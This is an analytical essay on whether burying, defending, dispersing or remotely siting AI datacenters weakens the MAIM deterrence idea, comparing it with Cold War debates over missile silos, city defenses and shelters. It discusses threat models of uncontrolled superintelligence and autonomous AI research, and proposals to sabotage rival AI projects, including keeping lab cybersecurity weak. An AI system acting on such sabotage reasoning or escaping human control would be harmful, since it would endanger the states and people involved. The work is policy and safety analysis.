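# Hardening, dispersal and remote siting of AI datacenters: do they undermine mutual vulnerability?

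## What is mutual vulnerability between AI projects?

Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when each can badly damage something the other values and neither can prevent it. The usual example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities with nuclear missiles. Since 2025 some strategists have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. The most capable AI systems depend on datacenters, which are buildings full of specialized chips with the power and cooling to run them. A rival state could disable those buildings, and the strategists argue that this gives every state a reason not to race for AI dominance. Owners can change how exposed their datacenters are by burying them, defending them from the air, spreading computing over many sites or building away from cities. Whether they should is disputed, because a state that protects its datacenters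 also makes it harder for rivals to stop it from pursuing AI dominance.

Suppose one of two rival states starts to dig beside its largest AI datacenter. Satellite pictures show tunnel entrances and a concrete plant, and analysts in the rival capital expect the chips to move underground within two years. The owner may be worried about drones from a third country, or it may be planning to build an AI system that its rival would find intolerable and want the chips safe first. The pictures are consistent with both explanations. A rival that believes the second can accept the loss of its leverage, buy heavier weapons, or strike while the halls are still above ground. Such a strike would be a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects its position to be worse later.

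Reuters reported that the United Arab Emirates is rethinking a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi after Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon datacenters in the region (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The 10-square-mile campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering underground halls, interceptors and jamming equipment. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to final, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

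The Russian telecoms operator Rostelecom is considering underground datacenters as protection against drones, according to ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026). Weeks earlier, Ukrainian drones had knocked out three datacenters of the internet company Yandex, an attack described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Russia is also considering concealment, according to Cawley's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026). Recent air attacks are enough to explain the plans in both countries, but they would not explain the same digging at the largest American or Chinese site.

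### Why frontier AI depends on large sites

Developers train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, on many thousands of chips. Each chip processes a share of the data, then the chips combine their results and update the model. This cycle repeats a very large number of times. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, so developers have a strong incentive to put as many as possible in one place. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks datacenters, finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

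The largest known site by power is Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power, the power available to the computing hardware alone, at about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures are estimates, and Epoch expects roughly four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

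Epoch AI covers 96 AI datacenters with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and the five largest account for 3.9 gigawatts, or about a quarter. That share somewhat overstates how concentrated AI computing is, because much of it is outside these sites. In September 2026, when the database held 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that they contained 44% of global AI computing. More than half was elsewhere, some of it in smaller facilities that are harder to find. A large site also doesn't necessarily serve a single training run, since its owner can divide it among many users and jobs. Losing New Carlisle would badly hurt one developer but would not end American AI.

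Sites of this size are also hard to hide and slow to replace. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the chillers and cooling towers that remove it show up in satellite images. Epoch AI measures that equipment to estimate a site's power. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total facility power. The typical cost is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. At that rate, a second New Carlisle would cost about $46 billion. Rebuilding after an attack could be faster if the land and grid connection survived, or much slower if the owner could not buy chips.

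### The argument for mutual restraint

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the case for deterrence in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* briefly summarizes the paper, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics at more length in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

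The argument begins with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. If a state had it, rivals would lose whether or not that state kept control of it. A state with sole control could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control, it would endanger every country, including itself. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would hardly rely on American assurances.

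Rivals are also able to act. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier datacenters are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. They call security at most AI labs remarkably lax, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A state that makes a bid for dominance should therefore expect sabotage, which gives it a reason to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation builds the next.

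Sabotage here ranges from espionage, which a state needs in order to know what its rival is building, to covert interference and cyberattacks on the project, and finally to physical strikes on datacenters. A state that starts with the less severe acts can signal its alarm and leave the rival time to stop.

Critics dispute MAIM's premises. Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether any state could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will struggle to observe each other's progress as well as MAIM requires. The limits of Epoch's methods partly support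 him, because analysts can measure the chillers on a roof from satellite images but can't tell whether the chips below are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Barnett and Scher (2025) set out a condition for mutual vulnerability in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier AI. They argue that a standoff based on sabotage holds only if each state can detect and disrupt a dangerous project in less than its rival's "breakout time", the time a country would need to advance in secret beyond permitted capabilities. Security at AI labs would therefore have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and disrupt it.

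### Deterrence and stability

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes two forms that deterrence has historically taken. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of harm in response to an action. For example, a government doesn't bomb its neighbor's power stations because it expects the neighbor to bomb its power stations in return. Deterrence by denial means convincing an opponent that its attempt will fail, as when a government does not begin a giant training run because it expects rivals to disable the datacenter before the run ends.

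MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it does not depend on retaliation, or even on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. Their comparison is with American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. This matters a good deal for the question of protection, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let V be what a state expects to gain from a successful project, C the cost of the project, and p the chance that rivals stop it. If failure costs the state nothing beyond the project itself, going ahead pays when

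(1 − p) × V > C

which means that sabotage deters only if p is greater than 1 − C/V. Take a project that costs $46 billion and would be worth ten times that to its owner (a figure invented for the illustration). Rivals then need better than a 90% chance of stopping it. If burial cut their chance from 95% to 80%, the project would go from a bad bet to a good one. And a government that expected to dominate the world would put V far higher than $460 billion, which pushes the threshold toward certainty.

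Iskander Rehman and colleagues have raised a related objection, that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its AI program, because it loses the program either way. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but answer that the threat would still slow it down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and would push it toward less alarming research methods. This is a fair defense of the claim that sabotage can slow a state down, but a weaker defense of the claim that states will hold back voluntarily, at least while the potential gains look large.

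The threat of punishment could compensate for weaker denial if sabotage brought losses beyond the project itself, but those losses would fall unevenly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese site in Inner Mongolia with computing capacity equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis and the world's largest by this measure, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million. If the two countries traded strikes on datacenters, the United States would have far more hardware to lose. Denial does not require both sides to have similar amounts to lose, because an attack can stop a small project as completely as a large one.

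Two further terms describe whether a standoff is safe. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first during a confrontation. For instance, two navies may face each other over a blockade while neither government orders a strike on the other's datacenters, because striking first would gain it nothing it could not get by waiting. Arms-race stability means that neither side's purchases push the other to build more in reply. If one state adds guns against small drones, for example, a rival whose plans never relied on small drones has no reason to buy anything new. A measure can improve one kind of stability and weaken the other. A finished bunker might remove any reason to strike in a crisis but still lead one side to dig deeper halls and the other to build heavier bombs.

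### What protection can change

Four measures come up repeatedly. Burial puts the computing halls under soil or rock. It is the most ambitious kind of hardening, which means making a site able to survive attack and also includes blast-resistant concrete and protected power and cooling. Air defense, a form of active defense, uses interceptors, guns or jamming to stop weapons before they land. Dispersal spreads computing over many separate sites so that losing a few does not stop the project. Remote siting places datacenters far from large populations.

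Discussions of datacenter vulnerability tend to conflate several factors that hardening, dispersal and remote siting affect differently. These are whether a rival can find the site, whether a weapon can reach it and then destroy it, whether and how quickly the owner can replace what it lost, and whether an attack would harm people and services unconnected to the AI project. The table gives the likely direction of each effect.

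| Measure | Finding the site | Reaching it | Destroying it | Replacing it | Other harm from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | Slightly harder; digging and cooling equipment still show | Little change | Harder for the halls, less so for power and cooling on the surface | Slower and dearer | Little change |
| Air defense | No harder; radars and launchers may draw attention | Harder | No change once a weapon gets through | No change | Debris may fall nearby |
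| Dispersal | Harder if the sites are small | More targets to reach | No change at any one site | Faster, if surviving sites can take over the work | Smaller at each site, but in more places |
| Remote siting | Little change | Depends on the distance from borders and coasts | No change | Possibly slower, far from workers and power lines | Much less |

For deterrence by denial, the most important effects are on how easily a datacenter can be found, reached, destroyed and replaced, because together these determine p. Remote siting barely changes p. It mainly changes how many civilians an attack would kill, how much outrage it would provoke and how likely it would be to start a wider war.

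Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's advice follows that division. They want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that a state which hardened its project while refusing transparency and talks would give its rivals ample confirmation of hostile intent. Yet the 2025 paper also recommends building datacenters away from cities, so that an attack on one does not grow into a broader conflict. The chips would stay within a rival's reach, but an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

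A government considering a strike may hold back partly because people live near the target, so a datacenter in the desert could be safer for civilians but more likely to be attacked. It is also difficult to leave a site vulnerable to one rival's weapons while protecting it from everyone else's. Iran's missile and drone attacks on the Gulf in March, for example, were retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes and had nothing to do with a race to superintelligence. Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for the AI campus soon afterward.

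## Why were some nuclear defenses called destabilizing and others stabilizing?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's advice against hardening AI projects resembles a Cold War warning that a country defending itself against attack can make war more likely. Many strategists said this about defenses for cities, but most of them also wanted both superpowers to protect their nuclear weapons, which they considered stabilizing. In the 1960s, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued against a heavy missile defense for American cities, while his department put missiles in concrete silos and submarines at great expense.

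### Protecting the weapons that retaliate

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that two countries with nuclear weapons would not automatically deter each other, although many Western commentators in the 1950s assumed they would. In his view, a bomber deters nobody if the enemy can destroy it on the runway. Deterrence requires weapons that can survive an attack and still be used to retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike force.

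Wohlstetter disputed a claim by the journalist Richard Rovere that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He imagined the ten bombers at ten separate points, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside a bomb's crater. Even then, he calculated, the chance that one of them would survive an attack on that scale was about one in a million.

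Surviving an attack was only one of six requirements for a second-strike force. The force also had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's interceptors, and destroy its targets despite any shelters or evacuation. Weapons that met one requirement well often met another badly. Polaris missile submarines, for example, were hard to find, but an enemy might jam their communications or destroy the centers that sent their orders.

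Shelters for Soviet cities weakened deterrence because they reduced the damage that American retaliation could do. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. If the residents had shelters that withstood 100 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, the attacker would need about 60 weapons, and shelters in deep rock could raise the number above a thousand. Concrete shelters for American bombers had the opposite effect on deterrence because they made retaliation more certain.

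Vulnerable weapons are also dangerous in a crisis, because they give both sides a reason to shoot first. When Wohlstetter wrote, the United States was preparing to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, well within range of Soviet forces. The missiles were slow to launch because crews could not keep them loaded with liquid oxygen for long. A Soviet general could hope to destroy them before they flew, and an American general who feared this would want to fire them early. *On Escalation and Deterrence* (Pool, 1961) described such "soft first-strike weapons" as the villains of the strategic writing of the day. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), by the economist Thomas Schelling, had already examined how each side's fear of the other's fear might multiply the risk.

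A country can therefore benefit when its enemy's retaliatory weapons are safe. Schelling argued this in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), an essay in the *Daedalus* special issue *Arms Control*. He wrote that even rivals that completely distrust each other share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first. He and Morton Halperin developed the idea in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, which treated arms control as military cooperation between enemies.

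Schelling's essay also reversed the usual moral ranking of weapons. A weapon that can destroy the enemy's missiles (counterforce) tempts its owner to strike first, while one that can destroy only cities and industry (countervalue) is useful for little except retaliation. Schelling compared two forces of the second kind to an exchange of hostages. He treated defenses around missile sites as potentially useful because they would make retaliatory forces less vulnerable, so he did not object to missile defense in general.

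By 1967 much of this was official American policy. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that year, McNamara defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise attack, and "first-strike capability" as the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. He said the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground and another 656 on 41 submarines, most of which were at sea at any time. He was confident that the Soviet Union could not acquire a first-strike capability against this force.

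### The arithmetic of silos and warheads

A silo is an underground concrete shaft that holds a missile. How much it helps depends on two distances. The lethal radius, R, is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The median miss distance, M, is the distance from the target within which half of the attacker's warheads land. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/M)²)

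If both distances are 200 meters, the chance is 50%. If engineers then strengthen the silo until the lethal radius falls to 100 meters, the chance drops to 1 − 0.5^0.25, or about 16%, and the attacker needs four warheads to do what one did before. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, notes that an attacker who may have been able to destroy an unprotected missile on the surface for many years can lose that ability when the missile moves into a hardened silo.

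The attacker can regain that ability by aiming better. Against the stronger silo, a median miss of 100 meters restores the 50% chance of destroying it, and a median miss of 50 meters raises the chance to 94%. Using bigger warheads is much less efficient. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power, so a warhead would have to be eight times as powerful to match a halving of the miss distance. Guidance has improved so much since the 1960s that conventional cruise missiles can now threaten silos that once took a nuclear weapon to destroy.

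The calculation changed again from 1970, when the superpowers began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. If an attacker assigns two warheads to each silo, a single ten-warhead missile threatens five silos. Those ten warheads could destroy fifty if the silos also hold ten-warhead missiles, but only five if they hold single-warhead missiles.

The table illustrates this with two rivals that have 100 silos each. In this example, each warhead has a 50% chance of destroying a silo, so two have a 75% chance, and the victim does not launch until the attack is over.

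| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's warheads before the attack | 100 | 1,000 |
| Warheads the attacker fires | 100, at 50 silos | 200, at 100 silos |
| Silos destroyed, on average | 37.5 | 75 |
| Attacker's remaining warheads | 0 | 800 |
| Victim's remaining warheads | About 63 | 250 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its own force and leaves its victim with most of its missiles. If each carries ten, whoever strikes first ends up with more than three times as many warheads as the other side. This is dangerous because both governments can work it out. The stronger silo doesn't solve the problem. Two warheads that each have a 16% chance of destroying it will succeed about 29% of the time, so ten missiles, carrying 100 warheads, would still destroy nearly 15 of 50 silos on average. The attacker comes out ahead because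 each destroyed silo held ten warheads.

The same consideration helps explain why two analysts of the period seem to disagree about numbers and dispersal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling imagined a country that needed 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, against an enemy whose missiles each had an even chance of destroying one. The enemy would have to fire just over 200 missiles if the country started with 200, more than 800 if it started with 400, and more than 2,400 if it started with 800. A treaty that limited both sides to small numbers could therefore make a surprise attack easier.

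Wohlstetter was much less hopeful about dispersing bombers. A squadron and its supporting aircraft might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it. Even allowing for misses and failures, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. He thought some dispersal was essential, partly because it would force the enemy to launch a larger raid, which is easier to detect, but he doubted that any country could make itself safe by adding bases. Each new base would hold a whole squadron that one missile could destroy, whereas the enemy might have to use one or more missiles to destroy each of Schelling's single missiles.

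This arithmetic describes an unrealistically smooth attack. The first explosion over a silo can destroy or deflect the second warhead, and no country has ever rehearsed a real strike on hundreds of silos at once. The victim might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrive, although planning to do so risks starting a war over a false alarm. Bennett (1980) modeled the uncertainties in *How to Assess the Survivability of U.S. ICBMs* and concluded that any Soviet attack on America's land-based intercontinental missiles would be very risky for the Soviets, at least as seen from the American side.

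American officials still feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy US silos and might exploit this "window of vulnerability" to expand its influence, as Pavel Podvig describes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). That fear helped persuade the United States to seek land-based missiles that could survive an attack and then strike Soviet silos. It built the MX, which carried ten accurate warheads. After years of argument over mobile and concealed basing, the government put fifty MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, whose locations Moscow knew. The United States had therefore deployed 500 counterforce warheads without the survivable basing it had sought.

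### The case against defending cities

Even a weak missile defense for cities can alarm an opponent. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds interceptors that can stop 200. If the side without interceptors attacks first with its full arsenal, 800 warheads get through and the defense barely matters. But if the side with interceptors strikes first and destroys 800 of its rival's warheads, it can stop all 200 that remain. The defense therefore gives its owner a reason to strike first. In a crisis, the rival may decide to fire while it still has all 1,000.

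McNamara used real estimates to make a similar argument inside the Johnson administration. If the United States built a $10 billion defense and the Soviets did not respond, he said, an American first strike would kill 70 million Soviets, while Soviet retaliation would kill only 15 million Americans. Moscow would feel it had to restore its ability to kill about 80 million Americans even after an American first strike. The United States would then have to enlarge both its defenses and its offensive forces. He expected this escalation to last two decades and leave neither side safer.

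McNamara made the case against missile defenses to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch in New Jersey in June 1967. A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin at the lunch as "bemused". That September, in the speech that defined assured destruction, McNamara warned that a heavy American defense would strongly motivate the Soviets to increase their offensive forces enough to cancel it out. He called this an "action-reaction phenomenon", according to the summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

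In the same speech, McNamara announced a light missile defense aimed at China, which had few missiles, and he hoped that it would not provoke the Soviets. In a *Memorandum* to President Johnson, Rostow (1967) pointed out that the system would also protect the Minuteman silos "to a significant degree" against a Soviet attack. The same interceptors could thus have defended American cities from one country and American retaliatory weapons from another, which made it hard to label the system as a whole stabilizing or destabilizing.

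### The case for defending them

The plainest argument for defending cities is that deterrence may fail. In 1968 McNamara himself estimated that some nuclear wars of the mid-1970s could kill 120 million Americans without significant missile defense, and that active and passive defenses costing $10 billion to $20 billion could reduce the toll to between 10 and 40 million. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) cite these numbers in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* and observe that even 10 million deaths would be a catastrophe, but that the difference between 10 million and 120 million is enormous.

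Donald Brennan was the most persistent critic of assured destruction. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians", he wrote in 1969, as quoted in The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*. He expected Soviet leaders to feel the same way about their own citizens, and he thought this gave the two countries a common interest in defense. He also objected on moral grounds, because most of the people killed in an American retaliatory strike would be innocent civilians. Brennan would tolerate assured destruction for a time, but he did not think governments should try to make it permanent.

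Brennan's alternative still relied on deterrence but measured it differently. The United States should be able to do at least as much damage to the Soviet Union as the Soviet Union had done or could still do to it, rather than promise to destroy a fixed share of Soviet society. If both countries had good defenses, both could meet that standard at low levels of damage. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn therefore disputed McNamara's prediction of an offensive arms race. The Soviets had traditionally emphasized defense and might answer an American system with one of their own. If they did, a race to build defenses would leave each side able to kill fewer people.

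This is a serious reply to the worry about arms races, but a weaker one to the worry about crises. While both sides have partial defenses and large missile forces, each is in the position of the country with 200 interceptors, and each knows the other is too. Brennan's world might be safer once the defenses were very good or the missiles very few, but the two governments would have to get there without passing through a period in which striking first looked attractive.

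That problem returned in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defenses against ballistic missiles. Supporters said SDI could prevent war more securely than the threat of retaliation. They also complained that many analysts had assumed their conclusion by measuring stability by whether both sides would suffer equally in a war, a definition that leaves little need for defenses.

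Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, tried to specify when defenses would help. In a February 1985 speech, he proposed radical cuts in offensive weapons, then a transition to greater reliance on non-nuclear defenses, with the final aim of eliminating nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes the plan.

Nitze's speech also set two criteria for any new defense. It had to be survivable, since otherwise it would be a tempting target in a first strike, and it had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that a country could add defenses more cheaply than its opponent could add the weapons to overcome them. If stopping one more warhead costs $10 million and building one costs $5 million (invented figures), the opponent can cancel a $10 billion improvement for $5 billion. With the prices reversed, the opponent would do better to negotiate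 or to build defenses of its own.

Adopting the two criteria meant conceding much of McNamara's case, because they rule out the kind of defense he warned about. They only partly solve the problem of the weakened reply, since a defense could meet both and still work much better after its owner had struck first. Administration officials saw the difficulty. A week after the speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam dictated a note about how to reconcile SDI with deep reductions in offensive weapons, and called this "a difficult point in our own thinking".

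### How the two sides responded

The best evidence that defenses provoke offensive weapons comes from the United States. A draft memorandum to President Johnson in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966) reported that by late 1966 the Soviet Union had begun to build a missile defense around Moscow and was deploying hardened missiles faster than American intelligence had forecast. American planners were already developing decoys and other aids to get warheads past such defenses, and they added multiple warheads, which could overwhelm interceptors. The treaty of 1972 restricted missile defenses, removing the reason for multiple warheads, but both countries kept adding them, and they then became a threat to silos.

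Soviet behavior fits the theory less well. Boylan and colleagues note that when the United States greatly strengthened its air defenses in the 1950s, the Soviets did not respond with significantly more or better bombers. But Moscow was then turning to ballistic missiles, which no air defense of the time could stop. The possibility that it chose to bypass the American defenses weakens this evidence against the theory.

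Their other example fits McNamara's argument less well. The Soviets did not criticize Sentinel, the light system of 1967 designed mainly to defend cities, and treated it as ordinary prudence. The United States then changed it into Safeguard, which emphasized defending missile silos and should have been more acceptable under the theory. Soviet commentators began making hostile remarks, though Boylan and colleagues admit that most of these were about the American "military-industrial complex" and not the system itself. Still, this example gives little sign that Soviet leaders classified defenses as American theorists did, and a measure is unlikely to reassure a rival that does not share the theory behind it.

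Much of the buildup on both sides also had causes other than the opponent's latest weapons. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) recounts a private conversation in 1962 in which McNamara advised President Kennedy to work out how many strategic weapons the country needed and buy twice as many. Wohlstetter later dismissed the action-reaction idea as a "portentous tautology". Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, observed that the Soviets built up whether the United States did or not. Krepon thinks the two countries always competed, though not always in step, and that the action-reaction pattern was strongest when missile defenses and multiple warheads were maturing in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

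According to Dam's note, the Soviets were threatening to build up their intercontinental missiles if SDI went ahead. But the United States never deployed the defenses that Reagan had described, so nobody learned whether the Soviets meant it. The years from 1985 to 1988 instead brought "remarkable advances in nuclear arms control", according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze.

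A more recent essay, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, argues that this history is also a flawed guide because the United States pursued both stability and the ability to coerce its enemies, and those aims often conflicted. American silos and submarines protected missiles that could be used to retaliate, but many of those missiles could also attack Soviet weapons. Soviet planners had no reason to assume that the United States wanted only the ability to retaliate.

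The historical record supports a narrower claim than McNamara's. A country that relies on retaliation will usually look for a way around a defense that threatens it, though not necessarily by building more of the same weapons. Defenses contributed to the arms race, but the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have built very large arsenals without them.

### Shelters for citizens and leaders

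Civil defense divided strategists along similar lines, but they agreed less about the facts. A 1969 Soviet manual claimed that early dispersal and evacuation could limit deaths in a nuclear attack to 5–8% of a large city's population. The American physicist Eugene Wigner estimated that fewer than five million Soviets would die. According to the columnist Joseph Alsop, when McNamara heard Wigner's figure he replied that if it was true, it was not enough. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn quote the exchange to show that assured destruction could create pressure for more weapons, since a planner who must be able to kill a fixed number of people needs more of them whenever the other side builds shelters.

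Later American estimates of what evacuation could do were much more pessimistic. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, collected studies of an all-out attack on the United States that also targeted its economy and population. In those studies, 60% to 88% of the population would die if people stayed where they were, compared with 28% to 51% if they evacuated, depending on the assumptions. Evacuation would save tens of millions of lives, but it would hardly make a leader confident about starting a war.

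Evacuating cities in a crisis could also bring on the attack it is meant to protect people from, though shelters and plans may do little harm in peacetime. An evacuation takes days, and satellites can detect it. Leon Gouré, a specialist on Soviet civil defense, feared that once the Soviets had emptied their cities, their leaders might be tempted to attack before people had to go home. An American president who saw the evacuation under way might also be tempted to strike before it was complete.

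Deep bunkers for political and military leaders are harder to classify. They help with Wohlstetter's third hurdle, because someone must survive to decide on retaliation and send the order. A president who expects to survive the first explosions can also wait for better information before launching. But leaders who expect to survive a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one, and an opponent that tries to deter them by threatening their lives loses some leverage. The U.S. Congress reviewed shelters, evacuation and continuity of government in the mid-1970s, while the country was adopting plans for limited nuclear war. Experts disagreed about whether those plans made war more likely.

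To judge whether a defense is stabilizing, an opponent needs to know both what it protects and what its owner can then do. A silo with one inaccurate missile protects a weapon that is good for little except retaliation, while a silo that looks the same from above but holds ten accurate warheads also protects the means to disarm the other side.

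## Is protecting a datacenter like defending a city or like protecting a missile?

Cold War strategists could support hardening missile silos and oppose missile defenses for cities because hardening preserved the ability to retaliate, while city defenses weakened it. Datacenters hold no missiles and few people, so it is not obvious which precedent applies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare fortified datacenters to missile defenses and propose that states reach understandings not to build such datacenters. Several analysts at the research organization RAND, however, think better-protected datacenters would calm a rivalry much as better-protected missiles did.

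### The comparison with missile defense

A good enough missile defense would have freed its owner from much of the fear of retaliation. Similarly, a state whose datacenters could survive sabotage would be freer to pursue superintelligence. Much like Soviet planners facing a heavy American defense, its rivals could then look for a way around the protection or act before it was ready.

Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that hardening can confirm hostile intent, but only in limited circumstances. In their account, rivals begin with mild sabotage to show their discomfort. Other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps" only if the owner brushes this aside and keeps hardening. Hardening alone would be weak evidence of hostile intent, because much of the evidence comes from the owner's refusal to talk.

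In an unsigned comment under Wildeford's article, someone apparently from the team behind the MAIM paper argues more bluntly that states should preserve mutual vulnerability even if technology starts to erode it. For example, states might agree to keep their computing centralized after they no longer need to. A state could also act alone by threatening to attack any rival project that tries to build a large underground datacenter.

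Barnett and Scher point out that governments could deliberately increase the visibility and the capacity for sabotage that keep such a standoff stable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Wildeford's co-author Oscar Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for artificial superintelligence (ASI) should oppose the highest standard of cybersecurity for AI projects. Rivals could then see what the projects were doing and, if necessary, stop them with a cyberattack instead of a missile.

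*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the same concern. It warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic attacks alone, which would be "dangerously unstable". Even a government that improved its security only to keep out criminals and terrorists could leave its rivals with no way to stop it except the most dangerous one.

### The case for resilience

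*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticized MAIM soon after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) restated the objections and offered an alternative.

The RAND group doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, especially since no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. A state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks may be able to block the attack, so the threat may fail against the state it is most needed to stop. The group expects both governments to watch each other for signs of a breakthrough with an intensity verging on paranoia, and it fears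 "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Their point about hundreds of targets applies to some attacks more than others. A rival would need to hit a great many sites to cripple the whole American AI industry, but might need to hit only one to interrupt a single training run. The owner could then try to resume the work elsewhere. Epoch AI's database of the largest AI datacenters contains fewer than a hundred sites worldwide. Delaney sets a fairly modest standard, counting sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by six months.

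Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence, but they blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that spies and military hackers would prepare to disrupt rival datacenters whether or not a written doctrine existed. Without a doctrine, a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war once it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models. They also reject the RAND group's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they think the state seeking total dominance is coercing its rivals, who are defending themselves.

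This is a reasonable defense of MAIM against the charge that it creates the danger, but a weaker argument for leaving datacenters exposed. If rivals would be tempted to attack anyway, and might do so by mistake, the owner has a good reason to make the attack harder.

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and Washington would back its commitment with transparency and restraint in how it used new AI capabilities. Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough between countries that trust each other so little. He also wants much better intelligence on rival AI programs and continued investment, so that the United States never falls decisively behind.

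Mazarr mainly emphasizes resilience. Some of the measures are for society in general, such as stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice running essential services in a degraded state. Mazarr would also hide and disperse parts of the AI infrastructure, defend it actively against physical and virtual attack, harden likely targets and add redundancy. The aim is to prevent anyone from launching a successful preemptive strike on American AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend nearly the opposite.

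Mazarr also cites the Cold War precedent in support of his own position. He argues that MAIM "inverts" the logic of nuclear deterrence, which worked because neither side could launch a successful first strike. MAIM would instead base the relationship on the threat of striking first.

Mazarr is right about half of the logic of assured destruction. It required American missiles that could survive an attack, as he stresses, but it also required Soviet cities that those missiles could reach. He and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can both describe the Cold War accurately and still disagree about datacenters, because he compares a datacenter to a protected missile and they compare it to an exposed city.

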